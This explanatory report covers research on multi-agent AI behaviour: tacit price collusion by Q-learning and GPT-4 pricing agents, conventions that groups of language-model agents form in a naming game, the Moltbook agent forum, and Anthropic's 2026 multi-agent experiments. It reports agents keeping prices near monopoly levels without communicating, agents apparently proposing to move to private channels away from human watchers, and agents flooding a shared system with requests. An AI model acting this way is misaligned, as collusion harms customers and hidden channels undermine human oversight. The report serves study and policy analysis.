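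On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again about 1.2706 times profnath's. The next Monday a new copy cost $976.98, and Eisen suspected a second spiral. But six daily cycles from $134.97 would have raised the price to only about $562, so somebody had probably changed a rule or entered a price by hand.

Neither seller intended this joint behaviour, but it was not collusion, because nobody paid the price and the sellers earned nothing from it. It fits "destabilising dynamics", one of the risk factors that Hammond and colleagues list.

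### Learning to keep prices high

Neither bookseller's rule took any account of profit. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied programs that learn from their profits through trial and error, using a standard method called Q-learning. In their main experiment, two programs sell similar products that each cost 1 to make. In every period both post a price at the same time and then collect their profits. This formula gives the demand for the first product, scaled here to 100 customers:

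```
q1 = 100 × e^((2 − p1)/0.25) / ( e^((2 − p1)/0.25) + e^((2 − p2)/0.25) + 1 )
```

Here p1 and p2 are the two prices, q1 is the number of customers who buy the first product, and the final 1 stands for the option of buying neither. The first seller's profit is (p1 − 1) × q1.

If the market opened only once, competition would push both prices to about 1.47, where neither seller can gain by changing its price alone. Economists call this the Bertrand–Nash price. A single owner of both products would charge the monopoly price, about 1.92. The formula gives these profits:

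| First seller's price | Second seller's price | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 41.0 | 20.2 |

When both sellers charge 1.92, either can gain about 7 for one period by cutting its price to 1.66. But if the rival responds by charging the competitive price, both earn about 11 less per period than they did at 1.92, for as long as the price war lasts. A seller that expects this response does better to keep its price at 1.92. Economists call this pattern of reward and punishment collusion. The sellers don't need to exchange messages to sustain it, because each can see the other's price.

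A Q-learning program keeps a table of scores. Calvano and colleagues allowed 15 prices and let each program remember only the two prices from the previous period. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 situations with 15 possible responses each, or 3,375 scores. After every period, the program updates the score of the price it has just charged:

```
new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + 0.95 × best score in the next situation)
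```

The learning rate α determines how much the latest experience counts, and 0.95 is the weight given to future profits. The programs start by choosing prices at random, then choose the best-scoring price more and more often.

Suppose both programs charge 1.92 and go on earning 33.7 per period. The score for staying there settles at 33.7 / (1 − 0.95) = 674. Undercutting earns 41.0 at once, but if it starts a price war, the best score in the next situation might be only 600. Undercutting is then worth 41.0 + 0.95 × 600 = 611, so the program keeps its price high. It has learned from recorded profits that undercutting tends to be followed by low profits, without any developer writing a rule against it.

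The experiments produced much the same pattern. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and measured how much of the possible gain from collusion the programs obtained, on a scale from 0% (the competitive profit) to 100% (the monopoly profit). The averages were between 70% and 90%. When one program cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a limited time, and then both gradually returned to their earlier prices. With three or four sellers, the programs colluded less, but still substantially.

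High prices alone would not have proved this, since programs may also overcharge because they have learned badly. In an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak (2008), programs without memory restricted their output even more than programs with memory, although they could not punish anybody. Calvano and colleagues therefore removed the conditions that punishment depends on. Without a memory of past prices, their programs made only modest gains. When the researchers lowered the weight of future profits from 0.95 to 0.35, the gain fell to 16%, and the coarse list of permitted prices could alone account for about 12%.

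These programs don't quite fit the definition of a conventional program, because their developers wrote the rule for updating the scores but left the responses to the learning process. An investigator could still examine them thoroughly. With both tables, she could look up what each program would charge in all 225 situations, or run copies, force one to cut its price and record how the other reacts.

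### Whether such learning is fast enough to matter

At mid-range settings, the pricing programs of Calvano and colleagues took an average of 850,000 periods to settle. That is 590 days at one price change a minute, or 97 years at one an hour, which is longer than most products stay on sale.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) summarises the doubts that such results have raised among other economists, who object that training is slow and expensive and that competitors can easily exploit the programs once a firm uses them. Calvano and colleagues call the time scale an open issue. They chose a slow method because it is simple to analyse, and counted a program as settled only when its best responses had stayed the same for 100,000 periods. Prices began to rise much earlier. They also found that even a clever opponent could gain very little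 from a program that had finished learning, but left open what an opponent could gain before then.

A firm could first train its program in a simulated market, although the result would depend on how closely the simulated rivals resembled the real ones. The objection about speed is hard to answer for a program that starts untrained in a live market. Evidence from actual markets doesn't settle the matter. Calvano and colleagues cite a 2015 count in which more than a third of the vendors of some 1,600 best-selling Amazon items had automated their prices. Firms rarely disclose how their software works, so the count doesn't show how many of those programs learn.

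### Language-model agents in the same market

A language model is already trained when it enters the market. Fish and colleagues, who first published their study in 2024 and revised it in August 2026, put pairs of agents running on the June 2023 version of GPT-4 into the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In each period, an agent received its instructions, the product's cost, a warning against prices above a certain ceiling, and the notes it had written to itself in the previous period. It also received prices from up to 100 past periods, along with its own sales and profits. It then wrote its reasoning, new notes and a price. The agents could not send each other messages, and their instructions did not suggest cooperation or reveal that the rival was a computer.

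Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of 300 periods each. Both versions made long-run profit the top priority and told the agent to explore different strategies. The "profit" version added an instruction not to do anything to undermine profitability. The "undercutting" version allowed risky or aggressive options for gathering data and included a reminder that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

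| Programs | Periods | Average price (competitive 1.47, monopoly 1.92) | Share of the possible gain from collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | About 850,000 to settle | Almost always above competitive, rarely as high as monopoly | 70–90% |
| GPT-4, "profit" version | 300 | Well above the "undercutting" version, sometimes above monopoly | Close to 100% |
| GPT-4, "undercutting" version | 300 | 1.69 | 55% |
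| GPT-5.2, "profit" version | 300 | 1.79 | 43% |

The figures for the language models come from the last 50 periods of each run, and the 55% and 43% come from applying Calvano and colleagues' measure to the profits that Fish and colleagues report. With one price change an hour, 300 periods last twelve and a half days, so the objection about speed has little force here, although the market is still very simple, with only two sellers.

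The last row comes from a February 2026 repeat of the experiment with GPT-5.2, a model released two years after the original runs. Its agents still priced well above the competitive level, but they gained less than GPT-4's agents had with the same instructions. Profits varied somewhat around the average, and the median corresponds to about 60% of the possible gain. One newer model with one set of instructions isn't enough to establish a trend.

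### Why small changes in wording matter

A manager could approve either version of the instructions without suspecting that one would produce near-monopoly profits. The reminder about lower prices apparently changed what the agents focused on, since it gave them no new information. Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents with each version whether a lower price would typically sell more, and the agents answered yes 20 times out of 20 with both versions.

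Fish and colleagues tried to lower prices by adding to the "undercutting" version of the instructions that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. In theory, a seller that cares less about the future should fear a price war less, and experiments with people have found this effect. But the agents' average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685. They also mentioned price wars in their notes 1.7 times as often, perhaps because an instruction to care less about the future still mentions the future.

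The wording of the instructions also affected the results in auctions. Two agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both. They kept an average of 11.5% of the item's value as profit when told that lower bids mean lower payments, and 0.6% when told that higher bids win more often.

Fish and colleagues looked for the cause in the agents' notes. Of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans, only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers went back to an early period of a finished run, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence such as "Avoid drastic price drops to prevent the risk of an unhealthy price war", and let the agent choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting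 lowered them by 0.038. The replacement also deleted the agent's other notes, but this happened in both tests, so it can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

This shows that the agents acted, at least to some extent, on what they had written. The evidence for punishment is weaker than for Q-learning. When its rival's previous price had been 0.10 lower, an agent charged only about 0.01 less with the "profit" version and only about 0.002 less with the "undercutting" version. The prices above the monopoly level suggest that some agents simply failed to find the most profitable price.

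Whether to call this collusion depends on the definition. Calvano and colleagues require a scheme of reward and punishment. Fish and colleagues use a broader definition, which includes any case where learning algorithms produce prices above the competitive level without having been designed to. Their results clearly meet this definition, but it is less clear that they meet the narrower one. Language Log's *More on algorithmic culture* quotes a theoretical result that also favours a broad definition: two pricing strategies that contain no threats can leave customers paying near-monopoly prices, with neither seller able to gain by switching.

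Q-learning programs reached high prices without any language, so the risk of tacit collusion did not begin with language models. But a firm can now get similar results from a general-purpose model within a few hundred periods, and a phrase in the instructions can affect how far prices rise.

### Removing the channel between agents

If agents can coordinate through prices, blocking their messages won't necessarily make them compete. In a pricing game in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents built on the company's Claude models reportedly maintained a price floor even after the experimenters removed direct communication. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese digest of the study, attributes price collusion without direct contact to public signals and notes that agents based on the same model behave very much alike.

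This similarity might matter a great deal, because two firms that use the same model get nearly the same judgement, whereas two human managers bring different experience to a price negotiation. Fish and colleagues tested part of this by pairing a "profit" agent with an "undercutting" agent, both on GPT-4. Prices stayed above the competitive level, but the "profit" agent charged less than it did against a copy of itself, and the "undercutting" agent earned more than its rival. A seller in that market would have a reason to change its agent's instructions, so the high prices could become less stable over time.

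Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing the market between them. *Institutional AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models chose how much of several goods to produce. With a lasting memory and no direct communication, the firms specialised in different goods (*Institutional AI*, 2026).

Neves and Bussmann (2026) ran a simulated two-seller market in English and in Portuguese. The agents colluded tacitly without being told to, and the choice of language affected the outcome. When the agents could communicate, they also began to mimic concerns about collusion.

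### What counts as an agreement

To prove price-fixing, an authority usually has to show more than high prices that move together. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, and European Union law forbids agreements and concerted practices between firms. A seller that sees a rival's price and independently decides to match it generally breaks neither law. Calvano and colleagues write that current policy would therefore not cover tacit collusion between programs.

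Suppose two suppliers' agents both keep the price of a chair at 85 euros. If one agent wrote "We'll stay at 85 if you do" and the other replied "Agreed", an investigator who obtained the messages would have an offer, an acceptance and the time of each. A Q-learning program's table of scores contains no such evidence. Such exchanges are a realistic possibility, since Fish and colleagues mention an experiment by Andon Labs (2026) in which language models had other means of communication and used them to collude. A court would still have to decide whether the agents' words count as an agreement between the two firms if no employee read or approved them.

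If the agents sent no messages, the investigator may have only their private notes, and only if the firm kept them. A note such as "avoid undercutting, it could start a price war" helps to explain the price, but it records one seller's reasoning about a rival. Such reasoning is normally lawful when a human manager does it, so the note might even help the defence.

Statements against collusion are no more conclusive. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether it would lead a seller into a cartel if it helped to set prices. It answered that it would not, and described such coordination as illegal and unethical. Yet an earlier version of GPT-4 had produced near-monopoly profits in their experiment, so a merchant could ask this question in good faith and still end up with an agent that keeps prices high. Similarly, the worries about collusion that Neves and Bussmann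 observed in transcripts don't show that the agents competed.

Firms may therefore not know what their own software is doing. The economist Timo Klein warned in 2020 that this could make self-taught collusion very difficult to prosecute. But in a May 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues, Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice said, "'The model did it' is not compliance." He was talking about what a company must understand about its pricing technology, and his remark doesn't remove the need to prove an agreement.

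A regulator could instead test the programs by running them against each other and comparing the resulting prices with the competitive price. This would work for both Q-learning programs and language-model agents. But outside a laboratory the regulator doesn't know the demand formula, so the competitive price is open to dispute. Banning particular phrases looks even less promising, given how harmless the "profit" version seemed.

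In some cases the best evidence of an agreement may come from people. The law firm Winston & Strawn, in 2023 advice cited by Fish and colleagues, calls it a red flag when a company adopts pricing software on the understanding that others in its industry use it and that it will help to stabilise prices. If two managers discussed this by e-mail before buying the software, their e-mails could be clearer proof of an agreement than anything their agents wrote afterwards.

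## How groups of agents form shared conventions: the naming game and Moltbook

In many situations, it hardly matters which option a group picks, as long as everyone picks the same one. Drivers can keep to the left or to the right, and suppliers can take "month's end" to mean the last calendar day or the last working day. A shared choice of this kind is a *convention*. A standards body can set a convention, as OpenPeppol does for date formats, but one can also develop through many separate interactions between pairs, with nobody deciding for the group.

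*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) tested whether agents built on language models form conventions in this way. It used the naming game, which researchers had already tried with simple programs and with people.

### How the game works

In the main experiment, 24 agents all ran on the same model, and a program managed the game:

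1. The program drew two agents at random.
2. It gave each agent the rules, a freshly shuffled list of ten letters, and a memory of that agent's last five meetings. For each meeting, the memory gave both agents' choices and the points.
3. Each agent picked a letter without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points. Otherwise both lost 50.
5. The program updated both memories and drew the next pair.

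The preprint *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024) includes the full prompt, which describes a game of 100 rounds with a single "Player 2". The agents were therefore not told that they belonged to a group or that their partner kept changing. Their points did not depend on the whole group agreeing.

The example below uses four agents and two letters, Q and M. The meetings are invented, but each percentage is a real measurement of how often Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, picked that letter when its memory held the same events.

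1. Agents 1 and 2 meet. Neither has a memory, so each letter has about an even chance. Agent 1 picks Q, agent 2 picks M, and both lose 50 points.
2. Agents 1 and 3 meet. After a mismatch the model nearly always switches to its partner's letter, so agent 1 picks M (95.1%). Agent 3 has no memory yet and happens to pick M too. Both gain 100.
3. Agents 2 and 4 meet. Agent 2 has switched to Q (99.5%), and agent 4 happens to pick Q. Both gain 100.
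4. Agents 3 and 4 meet. Each repeats the letter that has just worked, M for agent 3 (99.0%) and Q for agent 4 (99.7%), and both lose 50.

At its next meeting, agent 4 has a 93.6% chance of switching to M, while agent 3 has an 84.1% chance of switching to Q. In about 79% of such clashes, both agents switch and the two letters stay level. M gains an agent in about 15% of them and Q in about 5%. Once M is ahead, agents that pick Q fail more often and switch more often, until nobody uses Q.

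Groups of agents reached a convention with all four models that Ashery and colleagues tested: Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, each in its 70-billion-parameter version, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All except the Llama 2 groups had done so by "population round" 15. A population round is as many meetings as there are agents, so for a group of 24, 15 rounds is 360 meetings, or 30 per agent. In further tests with Llama 3, groups of 200 agents also reached a convention, as did groups that could choose from the whole alphabet.

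Groups of conventional programs can also converge on a shared word. In the classic version of the game, each program keeps a list of words. A speaker sends one, and if the hearer has it, both delete all their other words. If not, the hearer adds it. Ashery and colleagues found that this simple model matched the course of their own experiments fairly closely. But the simple programs have no built-in preference, so every word has the same chance of winning, whereas with language models some letters won far more often than others.

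### A bias that no single agent showed

Groups sometimes settle on a letter because individual agents already favor it. When Llama 3 agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they mostly picked A even with an empty memory, and their groups settled on A. But when the only choices were Q and M, single agents showed no clear preference on any of the four models, and most groups still settled on M.

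| Model | First choices that were M | Groups that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | None; the group leaves Q by itself |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

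Ashery and colleagues call this *collective bias*. It comes from how the model responds to particular memories, as in the 93.6% and 84.1% above, so a test with an empty memory can't detect it. Llama 3.1 agents picked M 50.8% of the time at their first meeting, 48.7% at their second and 56.3% at their third, so anyone who stopped testing after the second meeting would have predicted the wrong winner.

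The bias is very strong for the two newer Llama models but much less certain for Claude, because a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. The bias also depends on the letters used. With F and J instead of Q and M, Llama 3 groups settled on F in only 24 of 40 runs.

In a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, most of the same team studied the effect of group size (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025). They first recorded how likely each model was to pick each word for every possible memory, so that they could simulate thousands of agents without calling the model each time. They also replaced the letters with pairs of words that carry social meaning. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to converge on "gay". Given "her" and "his", groups settled on "her"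 with two models and on "his" with two others, although single agents on all four had nearly the same tendencies. Larger groups were more predictable. For each model and word pair, there was a size, between two and about 10,000 agents, above which every group that converged chose the same word.

A developer who tests one agent and finds no preference between two options therefore can't assume that a group of copies will have none. But the recorded probabilities make these groups unusually easy to investigate. An outsider can use the table of responses and a log of who met whom to trace how a convention formed, much as an investigator could use the Q-learning programs' tables of scores.

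### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

The last two columns of the table come from a second experiment. Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with meetings in which both sides had picked the same letter, then added a *committed minority* of agents that always gave the other letter. They counted the convention as overturned once 95% of recent meetings ended in a match on the new letter.

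In comparable experiments with people, the tipping point was about 25% of the group. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was close to that in both directions, while those of the Llama models ranged from zero to two thirds of the group. The Llama 3 figures come from only three runs per setting, in larger groups and with a shorter memory, so they aren't exactly comparable with the others.

A committed agent doesn't need a language model, since a single line of conventional code can send the letter Q every time. An outsider who wanted to change a group's convention would therefore need only enough accounts, and how many depends on both the current convention and its intended replacement. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) reports a pair of names for which 3% of the group was enough to switch the rest from one name to the other, while the reverse switch required more than 63%. It also reports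 that moving the group to a third name first can sometimes lower the number needed.

Each of these groups consisted of copies of one model. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) mixed models from seven families and found that the stronger model's convention usually took over. Larger models had more influence because they stuck more firmly to whichever convention filled most of their memory. If this holds outside the game, the habits of a mixed group of agents could depend a good deal on which firm supplies the most capable model.

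### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the experiment's code narrows an agent's options to the matched word after a success, which makes it trivial that agents repeat the word. They also suspected that the models' training data described such games and that the models were reproducing the known result. They showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the setup resembled. Most models identified a coordination game and correctly answered that the best move after a success is to repeat the choice, but fewer predicted that everyone would converge.

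In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the original experimenters argued that repeating a successful word explains how two agents come to agree, but that a group would never agree if every pair kept its first word. The four agents above were in that position after their third meeting, with one pair on M and the other on Q. The experimenters also asked the models whether they faced one player or a whole population, and the models always answered one player. A memorised script would also not explain why committed minorities succeed or why Llama 3.1 groups abandon an established Q without outside pressure.

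The reply answers the claim that the models merely recited a known outcome well, but it doesn't rule out a role for training. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that the models may have learned from their training data to repeat a choice that succeeded. The agents probably brought that habit with them, while their meetings determined which letter became the convention.

An independent repeat gives more reason for caution. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the game on 12 smaller open models, again with 24 agents and ten names. Ten models formed conventions in at least 90% of runs, and the other two never formed any. He then tested committed minorities of up to 40% on nine of the models that had formed conventions. The smallest minority that succeeded in at least half the runs was 20% for two models, 30% for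 two and 40% for three. For the remaining two models, even 40% was too few.

Seemingly irrelevant details could decide whether a group formed a convention. When Bin Tareaf presented the description of an agent's character as a table instead of a sentence, groups on Microsoft's Phi-3 went from forming a convention in 90% of runs to never forming one. Groups on Llama 3.1 8B went from never forming one to always doing so when the description made the agents self-interested.

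In Bin Tareaf's basic setup, every agent also saw the names in the same order, and the groups agreed very quickly. When each agent saw the names in its own order, groups on seven of the eight models he tried still agreed in every run, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the start, so this effect of list order doesn't undermine their result. Even with shuffled lists, Bin Tareaf's groups agreed at least twice as fast as the classic programs. That suggests that copies of a model share preferences that bring them partway to agreement before any agent has learned from another.

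### What the points and the lists decided in advance

The group's agreement on one letter is a clear case of emergent coordination, in the sense that no designer chose the letter and no agent could see the whole group. Agreement between two partners is not a clear case, because the experimenters told the agents to collect points and awarded them for matching. The experimenters also chose the possible answers, the pairings and the length of the agents' memory.

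Agents at work rarely get such clear feedback. A supplier's agent that takes "month's end" to mean Friday may never learn that the buyer meant Saturday, or may learn only weeks later from a complaint. The two readings are also not equally good for both sides, whereas in the game Q and M are worth the same. Since no letter is correct, the game can't show whether a group would follow a member that knows the right answer. In Anthropic's later experiments, some groups of Claude agents failed to follow such a member.

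The agents in the game also exchanged only single letters, which needed no interpretation. The experiment therefore provides evidence about how models respond to a history of results, but little about what happens when agents argue, explain or persuade in free text. Moltbook, a website that opened a few months after these exchanges between the researchers, contained plenty of free text.

### Moltbook

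Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents modelled on Reddit, opened on 28 January 2026. Its creator, Matt Schlicht, has said that he wrote none of the code and had his AI assistant build the site. According to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*, a person gave a sign-up link to an agent running on OpenClaw, a program for personal AI assistants, and the agent registered itself. Agents could post, comment on other agents' posts, vote them up or down, and create topic groups called "submolts". People could read everything but were not supposed to post.

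*Let There Be Claws* (2026) notes that Moltbook had reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February. By March the site claimed about 2.8 million agents, 2 million posts and 13 million comments, but two independent studies found far fewer active agents.

The posts that spread most widely seemed to show agents noticing that people were watching them and proposing to move to private channels. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, called Moltbook "one of the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent things" he had seen, but soon changed his mind and called it "a dumpster fire". Elon Musk wrote of the early stages of the singularity, the point at which machines would advance beyond human control. The programmer Simon Willison thought the agents were replaying science-fiction scenes from their training data.

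Researchers then measured what the agents had done:

- **Mutual influence.** Williams and Ferdinand, whose results *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) summarises, found that nearly all active agents were connected within a day, but that agents answered each other far less often than people do on Reddit or Bluesky. They concluded that the agents were mostly broadcasting.
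- **Attention.** The top 10% of posts collected 96.64% of all upvotes, according to a study cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026). This is more unequal than votes or wealth usually are among people.
- **Repetition.** The posts were strikingly alike across the site. Two groups of researchers did find individual agents that wrote about a wide range of things, as *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports.
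- **Norms.** Agents wrote about government, religion and their own identity, but Zhang and colleagues judged the exchanges behind these themes to be shallow.
- **Abuse.** *When Agents Talk* sorted malicious activity on the site into 74 classes and described two organised spam campaigns.

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) offers two readings of such results: either the site was a thin imitation of human conversation, or agents have a social life that looks very different from ours. The first seems more likely, but an agent that reads a post may still act differently afterwards without replying. Another study cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* found that 18.4% of posts contained language urging some action, but that figure doesn't show how many agents did what the posts urged.

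These measurements are also not evidence that a lasting norm formed. To show that, researchers would have to track a specific practice over time and check whether new agents adopted it after seeing others do it.

### Who was writing?

It is also unclear how much of the text came from the agents. According to TechRadar, the American broadcaster CNBC reported that people appeared to direct each interaction explicitly, so that the content depended on whoever wrote the prompt. If an agent proposes a secret language, its owner may have asked it to, and readers of the site can't tell because they don't see the prompt.

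For a time, even the name on a post was not reliable evidence of who had written it. Four days after the launch, journalists reported that a configuration error had left the site's database open to anyone. The database contained the keys agents used to log in, so a stranger could take one and post as that agent. TechRadar puts the exposure at 1.5 million keys, over 35,000 e-mail addresses and thousands of private messages. The Romanian news report *Meta achiziționează Moltbook pentru a accelera dezvoltarea agenților AI*, published by Mediafax, mentions about 6,000 addresses and more than a million credentials, and credits the security firm Wiz with the discovery. Moltbook went offline for a while, closed the gap and replaced all the keys.

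On 10 March 2026 Meta confirmed that it was buying Moltbook. Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr joined Meta's AI research division, and existing customers could keep using the site temporarily. Meta was interested in the site's registry of agents rather than the conversations. The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents* quotes an internal post in which Meta's Vishal Shah praised the team for creating a registry where agents are "verified and tethered to human owners".

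### Telling influence from resemblance

Suppose a thousand agents on Moltbook start ending their posts with the same phrase. They may have copied it from one another. They may run on the same few models and produce the phrase independently, as the Llama 3 agents did with the letter A. Or their owners may have seen a popular screenshot and asked for something similar. All three could be true at once, and nobody could tell from the posts alone how much each contributed.

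In the naming game, the experimenters could separate these causes. They wrote every prompt themselves, which removed human direction during play. They also measured what single agents chose before any contact, and they repeated each experiment many times. The most informative result may be the one that gave the weakest evidence of bias, in which 26 of 40 Claude groups settled on the letter M and 14 on Q. The groups all used the same model, rules and pair of letters, so the difference must have come from chance and from what happened between the agents.

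Moltbook ran only once, with no comparison group of agents that couldn't see the posts. The same problem arises with the conventions that OpenAI's test agents invented on their message board in July 2026, though there the company controlled the agents' instructions. A researcher with access to such a site could still make a similar comparison, for instance by hiding randomly chosen posts from some agents and checking whether they then write differently from the others. A registry like the one Shah described would help identify the owner behind a post, but the researcher would also need the prompt to find out whether the owner dictated it.

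## Claude agents working together and against each other: Anthropic's experiments of 2026

In the experiments that Anthropic published on 13 August 2026, the researchers, unlike Moltbook's observers, wrote the agents' prompts, could read their reasoning and repeated some tests a hundred times or more. All the agents ran on the company's Claude models, and the differences between the models were large. The oldest models tested were Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and the newer ones were Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5.

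### Searching for bugs with a shared forum

The clearest benefit came from a search for vulnerabilities, which are bugs that an attacker could use to break into a system. The researchers started 45 agents, each on its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), and gave them all the same prompt to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects and review each other's findings. The agents could coordinate on a shared forum, and a separate agent decided whether each submission was new and valid. Using the model Mythos Preview, the group found 266 vulnerabilities, while independent agents on the same model, each assigned part of the code, found 21.

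That is nearly 13 times as many, but the group also generated about four times as many tokens and searched more of the code.

| | Independent agents | Group with a forum | Group, core directories only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities found | 21 | 266 | about 133 |
| Tokens generated | 6.5 million | 27 million | 27 million |
| Tokens per vulnerability | about 310,000 | about 102,000 | about 203,000 |

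The researchers had told the independent agents to look in the core directories, which hold each project's main code. Roughly half of the group's finds lay elsewhere. Without them, the group's advantage per token shrinks from a factor of about 3 to about 1.5, and Anthropic treats the two methods as comparable. Both ratios are approximate. The last column still counts the tokens the group used outside the core directories, which understates its advantage. But the token counts include only what the models wrote, which probably favors the group, because 45 agents on a forum also have a lot to read.

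It's hard to tell how much the forum contributed, because the group also had a bigger budget and could choose where to look. A third group with free choice but no forum would have helped separate these causes, but the researchers do not report one. The model also mattered, since a group with a forum found only 41 vulnerabilities when using Opus 4.8.

The group found only 12 of the 21 vulnerabilities that the independent agents found, and the independent agents missed over a hundred that the group found in the directories they had been told to search. A firm checking its software would therefore do well to use both methods. Within the group, agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of vulnerability, apparently without anyone assigning these roles. Conventional bug-finding programs can also run in parallel and share useful test inputs, but their developers decide beforehand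 what the programs share and how they divide the work.

Adding agents doesn't always help. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide for developers, describes teams that spent months building elaborate systems of agents, then got equivalent results by improving a single agent's prompt.

### When one agent's work depends on another's

If one agent hunting for bugs misses one, the others can carry on. Agents that build a program together depend more on each other, because a change to one part can break another.

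In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes an early 2026 project in which 16 agents on Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The agents had no forum and no leader. To reserve a task, an agent put a text file with the task's name in a shared folder. If two agents tried to reserve the same task, git, the program that managed the shared code, forced the second to pick another. Git often could not combine two agents' changes and reported a merge conflict, which the agents resolved themselves.

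The system worked well while the agents had hundreds of separate tests to pass. The hardest part was compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, which amounts to one very large task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so having 16 agents was no help. Carlini, rather than the agents, worked out how to divide the task, using a conventional program. It compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and gave each agent's compiler only a random selection of the files, so that the agents met different bugs. The finished compiler had 100,000 lines of code and cost just under $20,000.

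In the August study, Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a fantasy game that people could play as text in a web browser. The agents had a forum and a shared code store. One version of the prompt told them to form teams, another specified which teams to form, and a third named one agent as chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. The choice of prompt made little difference. All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces, and none ran at human speed.

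The post *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) argues that the chief executive failed because it had a title but no power to cancel work or control a budget. This is plausible, but the researchers did not test a chief executive with those powers.

The models did differ in how they worked. On a shared code base, an agent normally offers its changes as a *pull request*, a proposal to merge them into the main version. In groups of 80, agents on Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and agents on Opus 4.6 opened 980, but few were merged. Many conflicted with one another, and the agents abandoned them. Agents on newer models got most of theirs merged.

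To find out how the newer models managed this, the researchers measured *code sharing*. For each file an agent worked on, they took the proportion that other agents had written. They then averaged these proportions, giving more weight to files in which the agent had written more of the code itself. Suppose an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another. Its score is

```
(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18
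```

A score near 0 means the agent kept to its own files. The median agent on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview scored low, so these models avoided conflicts largely by working on separate files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a fairly high score with a high rate of merging. A low score isn't necessarily a fault, since human teams also divide code by file, but it could also come from agents ignoring each other. Sonnet 5's more collaborative groups still produced poor games.

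### Copies that make the same choice

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents on the same model started at the same moment. Eighteen of them created a *branch*, a separate working copy of the code, and gave it the identical name "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic found the same tendency in quite different tasks:

- Several agents in several runs of a writers' workshop called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject.
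- When the researchers asked a group to build something impressive, over half of the agents chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images by following rays of light) or a compiler that can compile itself. They could have compared notes, but those with similar projects still hit similar failures.
- In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does it, the agents settled on one strategy and all betrayed each other at the same time.

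Shared errors are more serious than a shared branch name, because people often use several agents hoping that one will catch what another misses. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 10% chance of missing a certain fault. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1³, or 0.1%. If they are copies that always miss the same faults, the chance stays at 10%. Real copies with different contexts probably fall in between. The reviewers in the bug search were all copies of the agents whose findings they checked, so shared errors might have affected those results.

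Agents can also exhaust a shared resource by making the same choice. In another experiment, they had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and could not communicate. They wrote background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Identical conventional programs can jam a network in much the same way, and engineers have long dealt with this by making each program wait for a random time before it tries again. In this experiment, the agents wrote the programs themselves, so engineers had no code to inspect before the run.

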